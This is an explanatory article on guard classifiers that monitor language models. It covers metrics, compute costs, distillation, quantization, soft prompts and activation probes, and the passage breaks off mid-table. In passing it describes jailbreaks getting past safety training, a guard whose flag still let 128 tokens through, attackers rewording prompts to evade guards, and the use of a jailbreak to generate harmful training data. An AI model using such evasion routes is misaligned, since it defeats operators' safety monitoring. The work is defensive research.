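# Distilled guard models and scheduled safety checks for language models

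## What does a guard model do, and why is it expensive to run?

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that labels or scores the safety of text going into or out of a language model. Operators of chatbots and similar products run it alongside the model that answers users, called the watched model. The guard takes the user's prompt, the watched model's reply, or both, and returns a verdict, which may be a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1 that the operator compares with a threshold. If the verdict is unsafe, the surrounding software refuses the prompt or cuts off the reply. Many guards are themselves language models, usually smaller than the watched model, that their developers have trained further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text.

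Developers add a guard model because attackers can write prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the watched model's safety training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Safety training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding two guard models raised that to over 95%.

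### Checks on prompts, on finished replies and on streams

A check is one judgement by the guard. A prompt check happens before the watched model has written anything, so refusing at this point also avoids the computation needed to generate a reply. But the guard sees only the request, and a harmless-looking request can lead to a harmful answer. A check on the finished reply covers the whole text, but the user must wait for the model to finish writing and the guard to finish checking. Chat products avoid that wait by streaming, which means showing each token (a word or a piece of a word) as the model produces it. A guard on a stream judges the prefix, meaning the reply so far, and can stop the rest but cannot take back what the user has already read.

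Anthropic's system checked the prompt, then checked the reply as it was generated. The guard that checked the reply was a language model with a small extra layer that used the model's internal state at each token to estimate the probability that the full reply would be harmful. In training, every prefix of an example reply had the same label as the complete reply, so the guard learned to predict this from the opening tokens. In use, the system stopped the reply as soon as the probability exceeded a threshold.

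The moment of stopping matters a good deal. During a programme in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system, one report seemed to defeat it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an implementation error: participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged the reply. On a random tenth of the prompts from that programme, the team also measured what each guard added. About 14% of attempts succeeded against the model with safety training alone, 2% once it had a prompt guard, and 0.5% with both guards. (Many attackers had reworded their questions to slip past the guards, which probably keeps the first of those rates low.)

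Some products hold the answer back instead. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) describes a guard for customer-facing assistants. The assistant receives a request only after the guard approves it, and the user receives the answer only after a second approval. If the operator wants, the guard also rejects harmless requests that fall outside the assistant's job.

A guard can also check the actions of an agent, which is a language model that can call tools such as e-mail or a payment service. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads each tool call the agent proposes and the task's history before the call runs.

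### How to count a guard's mistakes

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 exchanges, an exchange being a prompt with its reply, and 100 of them are unsafe.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchanges | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe exchanges | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the guard flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 135, or 67%. F1 merges precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

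F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.77. Research papers on guards rely heavily on F1 and often report it out of 100. It can mislead because it depends on how common unsafe cases are in the test.

A guard can get a higher F1 on one test set than on another even though it flags a larger share of the safe prompts. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained ARBITER, a guard with 8 billion parameters that generates arguments for both sides before classifying a prompt. One version scored an F1 of 81.9 on the AEGIS2.0 test set and 68.8 on ToxicChat, but it flagged 38% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0 and only 5% in ToxicChat. The published precision and recall imply that ToxicChat holds about 13 safe prompts for every unsafe one, so even a low rate of false alarms drags precision down. Most AEGIS2.0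 prompts are unsafe, so a guard can raise many false alarms there without lowering its F1 much.

When most of an operator's traffic is harmless, users mainly notice the guard's false positives. The prototype that Anthropic opened to attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many refusals for a usable product. Raising a guard's threshold spares more safe text but also lets more unsafe text through. For the revised version, Sharma and colleagues set upper limits on the false-positive rate and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. When a reply is streamed, a single flag ends the stream, so a safe reply counts as a false positive if the guard flags it at any check.

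### Compute, memory and waiting time

A guard uses up compute (the arithmetic a processor performs), memory on that processor, and the user's time. The three often move separately.

A useful rule of thumb covers the compute. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and for each token that it reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. One pass over a text, a forward pass, therefore costs about

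C ≈ 2 × N × T

operations, where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens. A guard with 8 billion parameters that reads a 1,000-token exchange performs about 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 16 trillion, operations. A guard with 1 billion parameters performs 2 trillion. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text but stays small at 1,000 tokens.

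The relative overhead of 16 trillion operations depends on the size of the watched model. A watched model with 70 billion parameters uses 140 trillion operations to process the same 1,000 tokens, so the larger guard adds about 11% to that computation and the smaller one about 1.4%. The larger guard would double the computation if the watched model had 8 billion parameters.

The model's parameters must stay in the processor's memory whether or not anyone is sending prompts. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes to hold them. A model can need a lot of memory but relatively little compute. Persona Guardrail, for example, runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that holds about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. When Pal and colleagues compared candidates, the Qwen model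 returned a verdict in a median of 95 milliseconds, while an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters took 170.

A language model takes far longer to write 100 tokens than to read 100, although by the formula both take the same number of operations. The model reads its input in a stage called prefill. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the processor can work on them in parallel. In the next stage, called decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token written, the processor must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and it does little arithmetic with them before the next fetch.

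Decode would be even slower without the cache. As a model processes text, it computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token, which later tokens use through the model's attention mechanism. The server stores these numbers in the cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. The cache takes up memory and grows with the text. If two inputs begin with the same passage, the server can process that passage once and use the cached numbers for both.

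A guard that answers in one word therefore spends nearly all its computation on prefill, and much of that prefill may be repeated from one input to the next. Pal and colleagues' guard emits a single token, allow or block. The instructions and policy at the head of each input are always the same and make up about 93% of its tokens. With their state cached, the guard has only about 70 tokens of a 1,000-token input left to process. For 3 billion active parameters, the formula then gives 0.42 trillion operations instead of 6 trillion. Anthropic's streaming guard caches the state of the prefix as the reply grows, so it processes each new token only once. It takes its score directly from the extra layer, without decoding.

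### Overheads in four systems

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the system. Two guards built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, ran alongside the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team based the estimate on a random sample of Claude.ai queries, applied a cost to each input and output token, and assumed efficient caching. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this overhead was one of the things that limited deployment, and their successor system is far cheaper.

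ARBITER shows how much decode slows a guard. Before giving a short structured answer, it writes an argument that the prompt is harmless and another that it is harmful, each with a budget of 24 tokens, then a deliberation of up to 40. Islam and colleagues timed it on 500 prompts with a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. It took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard that answers without reasoning. That is about ten times as long, even though 88 tokens of reasoning would add less than a fifth to the arithmetic if the instructions and the prompt together ran to 500 tokens.

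It is harder to say how much the time spent on reasoning improves the verdicts. ARBITER had a higher F1 than a version that skips the reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.3 points, and a lower F1 in the ninth, by 3.2 points. But ARBITER was also trained with a new method, which puts more weight on the verdict than on the words around it, and Islam and colleagues did not try that method on the version without reasoning. Under ordinary training, reasoning before the verdict lowered F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. So some of the gain, perhaps most of it, may come from the training method.

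Uber's engineers started with a time limit. They wanted at least nine in ten guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, a target based on how much of an application's total response time a guard can take up before users notice. On one accelerator, with inputs of at most 4,096 tokens and between 5 and 50 requests a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. Once the load reached 30 requests a second, the slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds. These times cover the model call alone, without network or application overhead, and a complete exchange needs two calls. The system also rejects inputs above its length limit before they reach the guard, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. This keeps the times predictable, but it means refusing some users only because their inputs are too long.

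StepGuard is much slower per call, but its checks take up a small share of the total time per task. It has 4 billion parameters and writes a diagnosis of each tool call, which averages 195.5 tokens and takes 599.9 milliseconds. Zheng and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with the guard inspecting every call. Tasks averaged 4.22 calls, so the guard ran for 2.53 seconds per task. That was 7.24% of the total time, which implies an average task of about 35 seconds.

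Comparing StepGuard's 7% with Anthropic's 24% means little, because StepGuard's figure is a share of elapsed time and Anthropic's is a share of running cost. StepGuard's tasks are also long enough that 2.5 seconds is a small share of the total. In front of a chat assistant, the same 600 milliseconds would be six times Uber's target.

The raw times are also hard to compare. StepGuard wrote its 195 tokens in less time than ARBITER needed for fewer than half as many reasoning tokens and a brief answer, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the smaller model and how much from the hardware and serving software. ARBITER's throughput is almost exactly one divided by its time per prompt, which suggests that the processor handled one prompt at a time. A production server would batch many prompts together and process more per second. Islam and colleagues warn against comparing their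 times with those of an earlier study of reasoning guards, which used eight processors of an older type with batching switched on. In that study, unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to the waiting time, and one sentence of reasoning added 34.9%.

Response time also doesn't measure the quality of a guard's verdicts. The fastest model that Pal and colleagues tried, with 3 billion parameters, answered in 81 milliseconds but blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The four guards also judge different things. One checks for help with weapons, another for a broad range of harmful prompts, a third for requests outside an assistant's job, and the last for dangerous actions. A fair ranking would require the same texts, hardware and load, with recall compared at the same false-positive rate. The most reliable comparisons are within a single paper, where one team ran several guards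 under the same conditions.

Zheng and colleagues provide such a comparison, and it separates the two quantities that set a guard's total bill:

total cost = number of checks × cost of one check

On the same tasks, a rival guard, ShieldAgent-THU, took 896 milliseconds per call and averaged 5.86 calls per task. That comes to 5.25 seconds per task, about twice StepGuard's total. StepGuard's calls were a third quicker, and there were 28% fewer of them. Both guards inspected every tool call, so the agent must have made fewer tool calls under StepGuard.

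An operator can reduce the compute each check needs by using a smaller guard or one that reuses computation from the watched model. The operator can also run fewer compute-heavy checks, either by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger guard or by checking a streamed reply at chosen tokens instead of at every one. Checks that use less compute can give worse verdicts, and running fewer checks can let more text reach the user before the guard has judged it.

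## How is a large guard distilled into a small one, and what is lost?

Developers usually make a small but accurate guard by distillation. They run a large guard, the teacher, on many examples and train a small model, the student, to reproduce its outputs.

### The distillation loss

Each training step starts with an example, which may be a prompt alone or a prompt with its reply. The teacher returns p, its probability that the text is harmful, and the student returns its own probability, q. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures how far off the student is, and adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce it. A widely used loss has two terms:

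loss = (1 − λ) × KL(p, q) + λ × CE(c, q)

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

CE(c, q) = −c ln q − (1 − c) ln(1 − q)

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probability equals the teacher's and grows as the two move apart. The second, ordinary cross-entropy, compares q with the dataset label c, which is 1 for harmful text and 0 for safe text. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the label counts. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) gave the two terms equal weight in *HarmAug*.

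Take a borderline prompt such as "How do burglars open a locked door?" Suppose the dataset labels it harmful, so c = 1, and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the loss for three possible student scores is:

| Student's score q | KL term | Cross-entropy term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.178 |
| 0.85 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.117 |
| 0.95 | 0.324 | 0.051 | 0.188 |

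The loss is lowest when the student scores the question about burglars at 0.85, halfway between the teacher's 0.70 and the label of 1. Training on the label alone would push the student towards 1 for both this question and a request for bomb-making instructions, because both have the same label. The teacher might score the bomb request at 0.99. The student can learn from the gap between 0.70 and 0.99 that the question about burglars is near the boundary.

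There is little evidence that soft scores help when distilling guards. Lee and colleagues varied the teacher's "temperature", a setting that either spreads its scores towards 0.5 or sharpens them towards 0 and 1. The student did best at a temperature of zero, where every score becomes a yes or no, so they used yes/no verdicts in all their experiments. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta (2024) found in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* that, on Meta's internal test data, distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare soft scores with yes/no verdicts from the same teacher, so some of the gain could come from the teacher correcting bad labels.

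### Making up for scarce harmful examples

A teacher that answers only yes or no is still useful because it can label text that nobody has labelled. This matters most for harmful prompts, because public datasets contain too narrow a range of them, and a small student fits the ones it has seen but does badly on new kinds. A language model could write more, but safety training makes most models refuse. When Lee and colleagues asked a model directly, it complied in 13% of attempts, and a jailbreak raised that to 97%.

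The researchers used a model with 2 billion parameters to write 100,000 harmful instructions. A second model wrote a refusal to each instruction, and a third wrote a harmful answer. The researchers also kept a copy of each instruction without an answer, so that the student would learn to check prompts alone as well. The teacher, Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, then labelled every pair. Clustering software found 65 groups of similar prompts in the original training data and 332 after the researchers added the new instructions.

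The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text at once, so each token can draw on those before and after it, and it returns a score instead of generating text. Besides F1, the team measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks harmful text above safe text across all the cut-offs an operator could set.

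| Test set | Student F1 | Teacher F1 | Student AUPRC | Teacher AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (familiar to the student) | 0.758 | 0.685 | 0.827 | 0.813 |
| OpenAI Moderation (new) | 0.724 | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| ToxicChat (new) | 0.628 | 0.486 | 0.755 | 0.482 |
| HarmBench (new) | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Average | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.836 | 0.772 |

On average, the student scores higher than a teacher 18 times its size. One of the test sets, WildGuardMix, is easier for the student because it trained on other examples from that dataset. On the three new test sets, the student's lead comes entirely from ToxicChat, where the teacher does unusually badly. The student trails the teacher on both measures on the other two. (According to the paper's text, the student is ahead on OpenAI Moderation by AUPRC, but the paper's table shows the teacher slightly ahead.)

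As intended, the synthetic examples improved the student's results on the three new test sets, raising its average AUPRC from 0.784 to 0.840. They made almost no difference on WildGuardMix.

Running the student over the WildGuardMix test on a rented Nvidia A100 processor cost 2.2 cents, compared with 8.3 cents for the teacher. Time per token fell by 75%, and peak memory fell from 28.8 to 3.4 gigabytes. Lee and colleagues also report that the student needs only 0.6% of the teacher's operations per token, but their count for the teacher is about eight times what the usual formula gives for 8 billion parameters, so cost and time are more reliable measures of the savings. Accuracy drops quickly in even smaller students. A DeBERTa student with 71 million parameters had an average F1 of 0.644, and only 0.432 on ToxicChat.

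### Pruning and quantization

Even the 435-million-parameter student began as an existing small model. Fedorov and colleagues instead shrank the language model Llama 3.2 1B until it fitted comfortably on a phone, where memory is usually the main constraint.

| Step | Change | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16-bit numbers throughout | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 16 layers to 12, and narrower layers | 2.1 GB |
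| Quantizing the main weights | 16 bits to 4 | 0.9 GB |
| Quantizing the embeddings | 16 bits to 4 | 0.5 GB |
| Pruning the output layer | about 128,000 possible tokens to 20 | 0.4 GB |

Pruning removes parts of the network that contribute little to its output. The team measured how much each layer changed the numbers passing through it and removed the four layers that changed them least. In the remaining layers, they removed the units with the weakest average activity.

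Quantization keeps the parameters but stores each one less precisely. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. Each group of 256 parameters shares a scale, which is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.5. If the largest is 0.30, the scale is 0.04, and a parameter of 0.13 is rounded to 3 steps of 0.04, or 0.12. The team applied this rounding while the model was still training, so the parameters could adjust to the errors. Rounding after training was accurate enough for the embeddings, the table that turns each input token into numbers.

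The last cut, which removes most of the output layer, works only for a guard. A general language model must be able to produce any token in its vocabulary, but a Llama Guard verdict uses only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the hazard categories. The cut saved 131 megabytes without affecting the verdict.

Distillation from Llama Guard 3-8B then recovered some of the lost accuracy. (The paper's introduction names the older Llama Guard 2-8B as the teacher instead.) The final guard is 440 megabytes. On a Motorola Razr phone, it produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. The first token already contains the verdict, so the 2.5 seconds matter more than the generation speed, and would be a noticeable wait before every reply.

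In English, the compressed guard has an F1 of 0.904 and a false-positive rate of 8.4%. The uncompressed 1B guard has 0.899 and 9.0%, so compression caused no measurable loss in English. The 8-billion-parameter teacher has 0.939 and 4.0%, so the compressed guard flags about twice as many safe texts as its teacher.

Results were worse in other languages, which testing only in English would not reveal. The paper claims an equal or better F1 than the uncompressed guard in five of eight non-English languages, but its table shows this in only four (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese). In French, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.873 and the false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. In German, the false-positive rate more than doubled, to 13.5%, while F1 barely changed.

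### Students for ordinary processors

Many servers have no graphics processor, and large guards can take seconds per request on an ordinary CPU. To address this, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, most of whom work at the Brazilian technology company Quickium, distilled a single teacher into six very different students. They published the recipe in August 2026 as *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*.

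They chose the teacher by testing several guards that would run on their 8-gigabyte graphics card. Llama Guard 3 8B won again, although Meta has since released a successor. The teacher took 7.9 hours to label about 97,000 prompts from 19 public datasets, marking each as safe or as one of seven hazard categories. The team then split the prompts by licence, and about 75,000 had licences that allowed commercial use. When they added the other 22,000 to the training data for the smallest neural student, F1 barely changed and the false-positive rate rose.

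The students trained on the teacher's yes/no verdicts, without soft scores, using cross-entropy loss. About two thirds of the prompts were safe and only about 1,300 concerned self-harm, so a student could get a low loss by almost never flagging self-harm. To prevent this, the team multiplied the loss on each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. The multiplier for self-harm was about 9. This weighting mattered more than any other part of the training method. Without it, the smallest neural student's recall fell from 49% to 26% and its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

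The simplest student is a logistic regression on counts of words, word pairs and short runs of characters. TextCNN is a convolutional network that slides small pattern detectors along the text. BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. MiniLM and DistilBERT are encoders, and Qwen2.5-0.5B is a generative language model that writes its verdict as text.

The team tested them on 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, an industry benchmark of hazards, on 3,000 adversarially worded prompts, and on 600 harmless ones, many chosen because they look harmful. F1 here is an average over the seven categories, so a model must name the right hazard to score. The times are medians for one request on a six-core desktop processor.

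| Model | Parameters | F1, standard hazards | F1, adversarial | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 7.6 ms |
| Word counts | – | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1.1 ms |
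| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.439 | 0.477 | 20.3% | 1.3 ms |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.451 | 0.502 | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |

The word-counting model has the best F1 of any student on the standard hazards. It also flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, but its F1 doesn't reflect those false alarms because neither hazard test contains harmless prompts.

Qwen is the only student with a false-positive rate as low as the teacher's. The time in the table is for the team's 8-bit quantized version, whose F1 on the standard hazards drops to 0.467. This version takes 179 milliseconds on two processor cores. DistilBERT takes only 28 milliseconds on the same cores, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues consider it the best compromise, but it flags about one harmless prompt in ten. These harmless prompts are harder to classify than most ordinary traffic, so the rate in use would probably be lower.

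Qwen and the two encoders fall furthest behind the teacher on different hazards. Qwen's largest gap is on self-harm, where its F1 is 0.54 and the teacher's is 0.68, and its next largest is on sexual content. Both encoders nearly match the teacher on self-harm. Their largest gap is on harmful advice, such as dangerous medical or financial guidance, where DistilBERT scores 0.31 and MiniLM 0.29, against the teacher's 0.42. The test has only 100 prompts on self-harm and 76 on harmful advice, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

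### Small guards trained on labels

A small guard can also learn directly from labelled data. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters as a classifier and compared it with guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. GLiGuard's input is a list of tasks and their possible labels, such as "prompt safety" with "safe" and "unsafe", followed by the text to check. The encoder reads the list and the text together, and a small network scores each label from the encoder's output at that label's position. In a single pass, the guard can judge a prompt and its reply, name any of 14 kinds of harm and recognise 11 kinds of jailbreak.

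GLiGuard's F1 averaged 87.7 across five sets of prompts. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best of the larger guards, averaged 89.4, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 averaged 82.5. GLiGuard came second on replies. Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs measured up to 16 times the throughput and a seventeenth of the waiting time. One of the five prompt sets comes from the same collection as GLiGuard's training data, so the average is not purely a result on new data. GLiGuard also partly relied on a teacher, because GPT-4.1 supplied the training labels for harm categories and jailbreak types.

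*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) supports the same conclusion. LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, learned only from the labels in a public dataset of 127,465 conversations. It reached an average F1 of 82.9 over three kinds of moderation task. Two reasoning guards with roughly 1 and 3 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on the same data, scored 82.1 and 82.5. LeanGuard is also a newer design, and Na claims only that it is good enough for the task. Na estimates that it needs about a hundredth of the compute of the smaller reasoning guard, mainly because it generates no text.

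These results leave open how much a small guard gains from having a teacher, because HarmAug's comparisons all involve students with a teacher, and GLiGuard and LeanGuard have no distilled version to compare with. A direct test would be to train the same encoder on the same text twice, once on labels from people and once on a teacher's scores. The closest existing result is the 1.3-point gain at Meta. Distillation may add little for an operator who already has plenty of good labels. It is more useful when labels are missing, as they were for the seven hazard categories in the recipe for ordinary processors.

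### Compressing a guard's reasoning into ten latent tokens

Na tested whether the written reasoning that slows guards such as ARBITER improves their verdicts by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, with and without the reasoning. F1 was 81.35 with it and 81.42 without. When a trained guard generated new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them, so the verdict was mostly determined before the reasoning was written. These results agree with ARBITER's under ordinary training.

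Reasoning seems to matter more when the guard has to apply rules it has not seen before. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) built Latent Policy Guard for this purpose. It reads an operator's list of rules along with the text. One version reasons in words: it works out what the user wants, looks for the rules that apply, then gives its verdict and the number of any rule the text breaks. The compressed version keeps the verdict in words but replaces the first two stages with ten latent tokens, four for the user's intent and six for the rules.

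After each step, a language model normally turns its internal state into a word and uses that word as its next input. With a latent token, the model instead uses a transformed copy of its internal state as the next input. Each latent token still takes a full pass through the model, but ten of them replace a much longer written analysis.

The version that reasons in words is the teacher. One part of the loss trains the student to match the teacher's internal state in every layer at the point where the verdict begins. Removing this part lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. Another part trains the model to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from its latent tokens, so that the tokens keep the content of the reasoning.

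Li and colleagues measured the effect on DynaBench, where each example comes with about 14 rules on average and up to 91. They made the test harder by shuffling the rules, and in some copies they deleted the rule that the text broke, which makes the correct verdict "safe". With no latent tokens, the guard was right 68.1% of the time. With ten, it was right 72.2% of the time and took 871 milliseconds. Full reasoning in words added another 0.9 points but took nearly five times as long. The latent tokens therefore keep most of the accuracy gained from reasoning, though the guard is still slow compared with an encoder. DynaGuard-4B, a guard of about the same size that answers directly, took 242 milliseconds on the same test.

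### Moving the guard into the watched model

All the guards so far run alongside the watched model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) removes the separate guard. The student is the watched model itself, which learns a soft prompt of 100 vectors that the software places in front of every user prompt. The vectors work like written instructions, but training finds them directly and they need not correspond to any words. The watched model's own parameters don't change.

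The teacher is the whole guarded system, meaning the watched model together with its guard. In each training step the watched model, without the soft prompt, writes a reply y. The guard gives a probability α that the reply is safe. A guarded system would show y if the guard approved it and a fixed refusal otherwise, so the soft prompt should make each outcome about as likely as the guard would:

loss = −α × min(0, ln q(y) − ln α) − (1 − α) × min(0, ln q(refusal) − ln(1 − α))

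Here q is the probability that the model with the soft prompt gives to a reply. If the guard is sure that y is safe, α is near 1 and the loss falls as q(y) rises, whereas if it is sure that y is unsafe, the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Each term stops contributing once the model reaches the target probability. The method, called TV-DiSP, derives this formula from total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

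For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 512 tokens of context, producing one token takes 2.15 billion operations with no guard, 4.60 billion with a guard of the same size, and 2.35 billion with the soft prompt. The soft prompt thus reduces the computing overhead from 114% to 9%, and it adds less than 1% to memory use. When the watched model has 3 billion parameters, the guard adds only 39%, so the soft prompt has less overhead to remove.

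Unlike a separate guard, which leaves approved replies unchanged, a soft prompt affects everything the watched model writes. With the soft prompt, a model on a smartphone solved 48.5% of grade-school maths problems, down from 52.5%, and followed the instructions in 53.5% of prompts, down from 58.4%. The choice of loss also has a large effect. With TV-DiSP, the model refused 36.1% of safe prompts, almost the same as the guarded system's 35.9%, but it refused 84.6% when the soft prompt was trained on the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead.

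Some unsafe replies still get through. Under a well-known jailbreak called DAN, a larger guard rated 37% of the model's replies as safe without the soft prompt and 77% with it. The operator also no longer has a score to set a threshold on or a verdict to log, and must retrain the soft prompt to update the guard.

### Does a student match its teacher?

Papers often claim that a student "matches" its teacher, which can mean either that it gives the same verdicts or that it is right equally often. If a teacher is right on 90% of texts and its student agrees with it on 95%, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 85%, if the teacher was right in every disagreement, to 95%, if the teacher was wrong in every one.

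Measuring accuracy therefore requires test labels that don't come from the teacher. In the recipe for ordinary processors, they come from the benchmarks' own categories. By those labels, the teacher, Llama Guard 3, misses 1,520 of 5,761 harmful prompts, or 26%. If the teacher had labelled the test prompts, all 1,520 would have counted as safe, and a student that repeated these mistakes would have been marked correct.

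The soft-prompt results depend heavily on which guard model judges the replies. Llama Guard 3-1B was the teacher for the soft prompt, and Llama Guard 3-8B, a larger model from the same family, scored most of the tests. On HarmBench, the 8B guard rated 71% of the unprotected 1B Llama model's replies as safe, while Granite Guardian, a guard from a different family, rated 92% as safe. The soft prompt raised Granite Guardian's figure to 98%, so the improvement also appears under a judge from outside the teacher's family, although that judge rated far fewer replies as unsafe to begin with.

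A student model also learns its teacher's mistakes. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found two sets of mistakes before training. The teacher often failed to flag personal data, so they corrected the labels on 1,711 synthetic examples that had been written to contain it. The teacher also labeled as safe a couple of hundred prompts from collections that contain only harmful ones. The team could spot these errors because they knew where the prompts came from, but similar errors in most of the data would have gone unnoticed. The teacher also almost never assigned a prompt to two hazards, and the generative student learned never to do so.

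On the full benchmark, every model from 4 million to 8 billion parameters did badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of about 0.20. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the category is badly defined. They may be right, since advice to commit a crime overlaps with the crime category. But the shared failure is weaker evidence for this because every student learned the category from the same teacher. The students would probably all do badly even if the definition were perfect.

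Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two guards are equally good if one flags prompts more readily than the other. When any flag counts as a block, the Qwen student had a recall of 70.8% and a false-positive rate of 3.8%, the teacher 73.6% and 4.8%, and DistilBERT 77.1% and 10.3%. Recall and false alarms rise together across the three, as they would if the threshold of a single guard were lowered. The paper treats Qwen's low false-positive rate as an advantage over the teacher, but the difference is 23 false alarms against 29 in 600 prompts, well within chance. Comparing recall at the same false-positive rate would show which guard is better, but the paper kept every model's threshold at 0.5.

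Small guards look better when they are tested on the kind of data they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained Latent Policy Guard on GuardSet-X's training examples, and it beat DynaGuard-4B on that benchmark by 17.6 points of F1. Its lead was smaller on three test sets from outside its training data: 10.1 points on HarmBench, 3.0 on WildGuardTest and 0.8 on PolicyGuardBench. PolicyGuardBench is the closest of the three to the guard's purpose, because it tests whether a web agent broke a stated policy.

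New attacks can defeat both teacher and student. Lee and colleagues tested harmful requests and answers written as character codes, and both guards had an AUPRC below 0.5. The student was easier to repair. After 200 training steps on 25 encoded examples mixed with ordinary data, its AUPRC on such attacks rose above 0.9 and it kept its performance on WildGuardMix. The teacher took about twice as long to train and still performed poorly on the encoded text.

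## Can a guard reuse the work of the model it watches?

Even a small, well-distilled guard has to process a conversation that the watched model has already processed. To choose its next token, the watched model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer produces a new version of that list. In the later layers, a token's activations also carry information about the text before it. A guard that starts from the text must compute something similar. A probe is a small classifier that takes the watched model's activations as input, so the only extra computation is its own.

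The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns the score z_t into a probability that the text is harmful, and a score of 0 gives 0.5. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the watched model.

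Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. The probe uses so little compute that an operator can run it at every token.

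### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

Checking every token makes false alarms more likely, because a safe reply of 1,000 tokens gives the probe 1,000 chances to raise one. The training data also have only one label for each exchange, which doesn't show where the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways to address these problems.

They first replaced each score with the average over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

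z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Suppose M is 4 and the guard flags the text when the averaged score rises above 0. One reply is harmless, but its fourth token scores 5 because of the phrase "explosive growth". Another reply turns harmful at its fifth token. All other harmless tokens score −4, and all harmful tokens score 3.

| Token | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reply, score | 5 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
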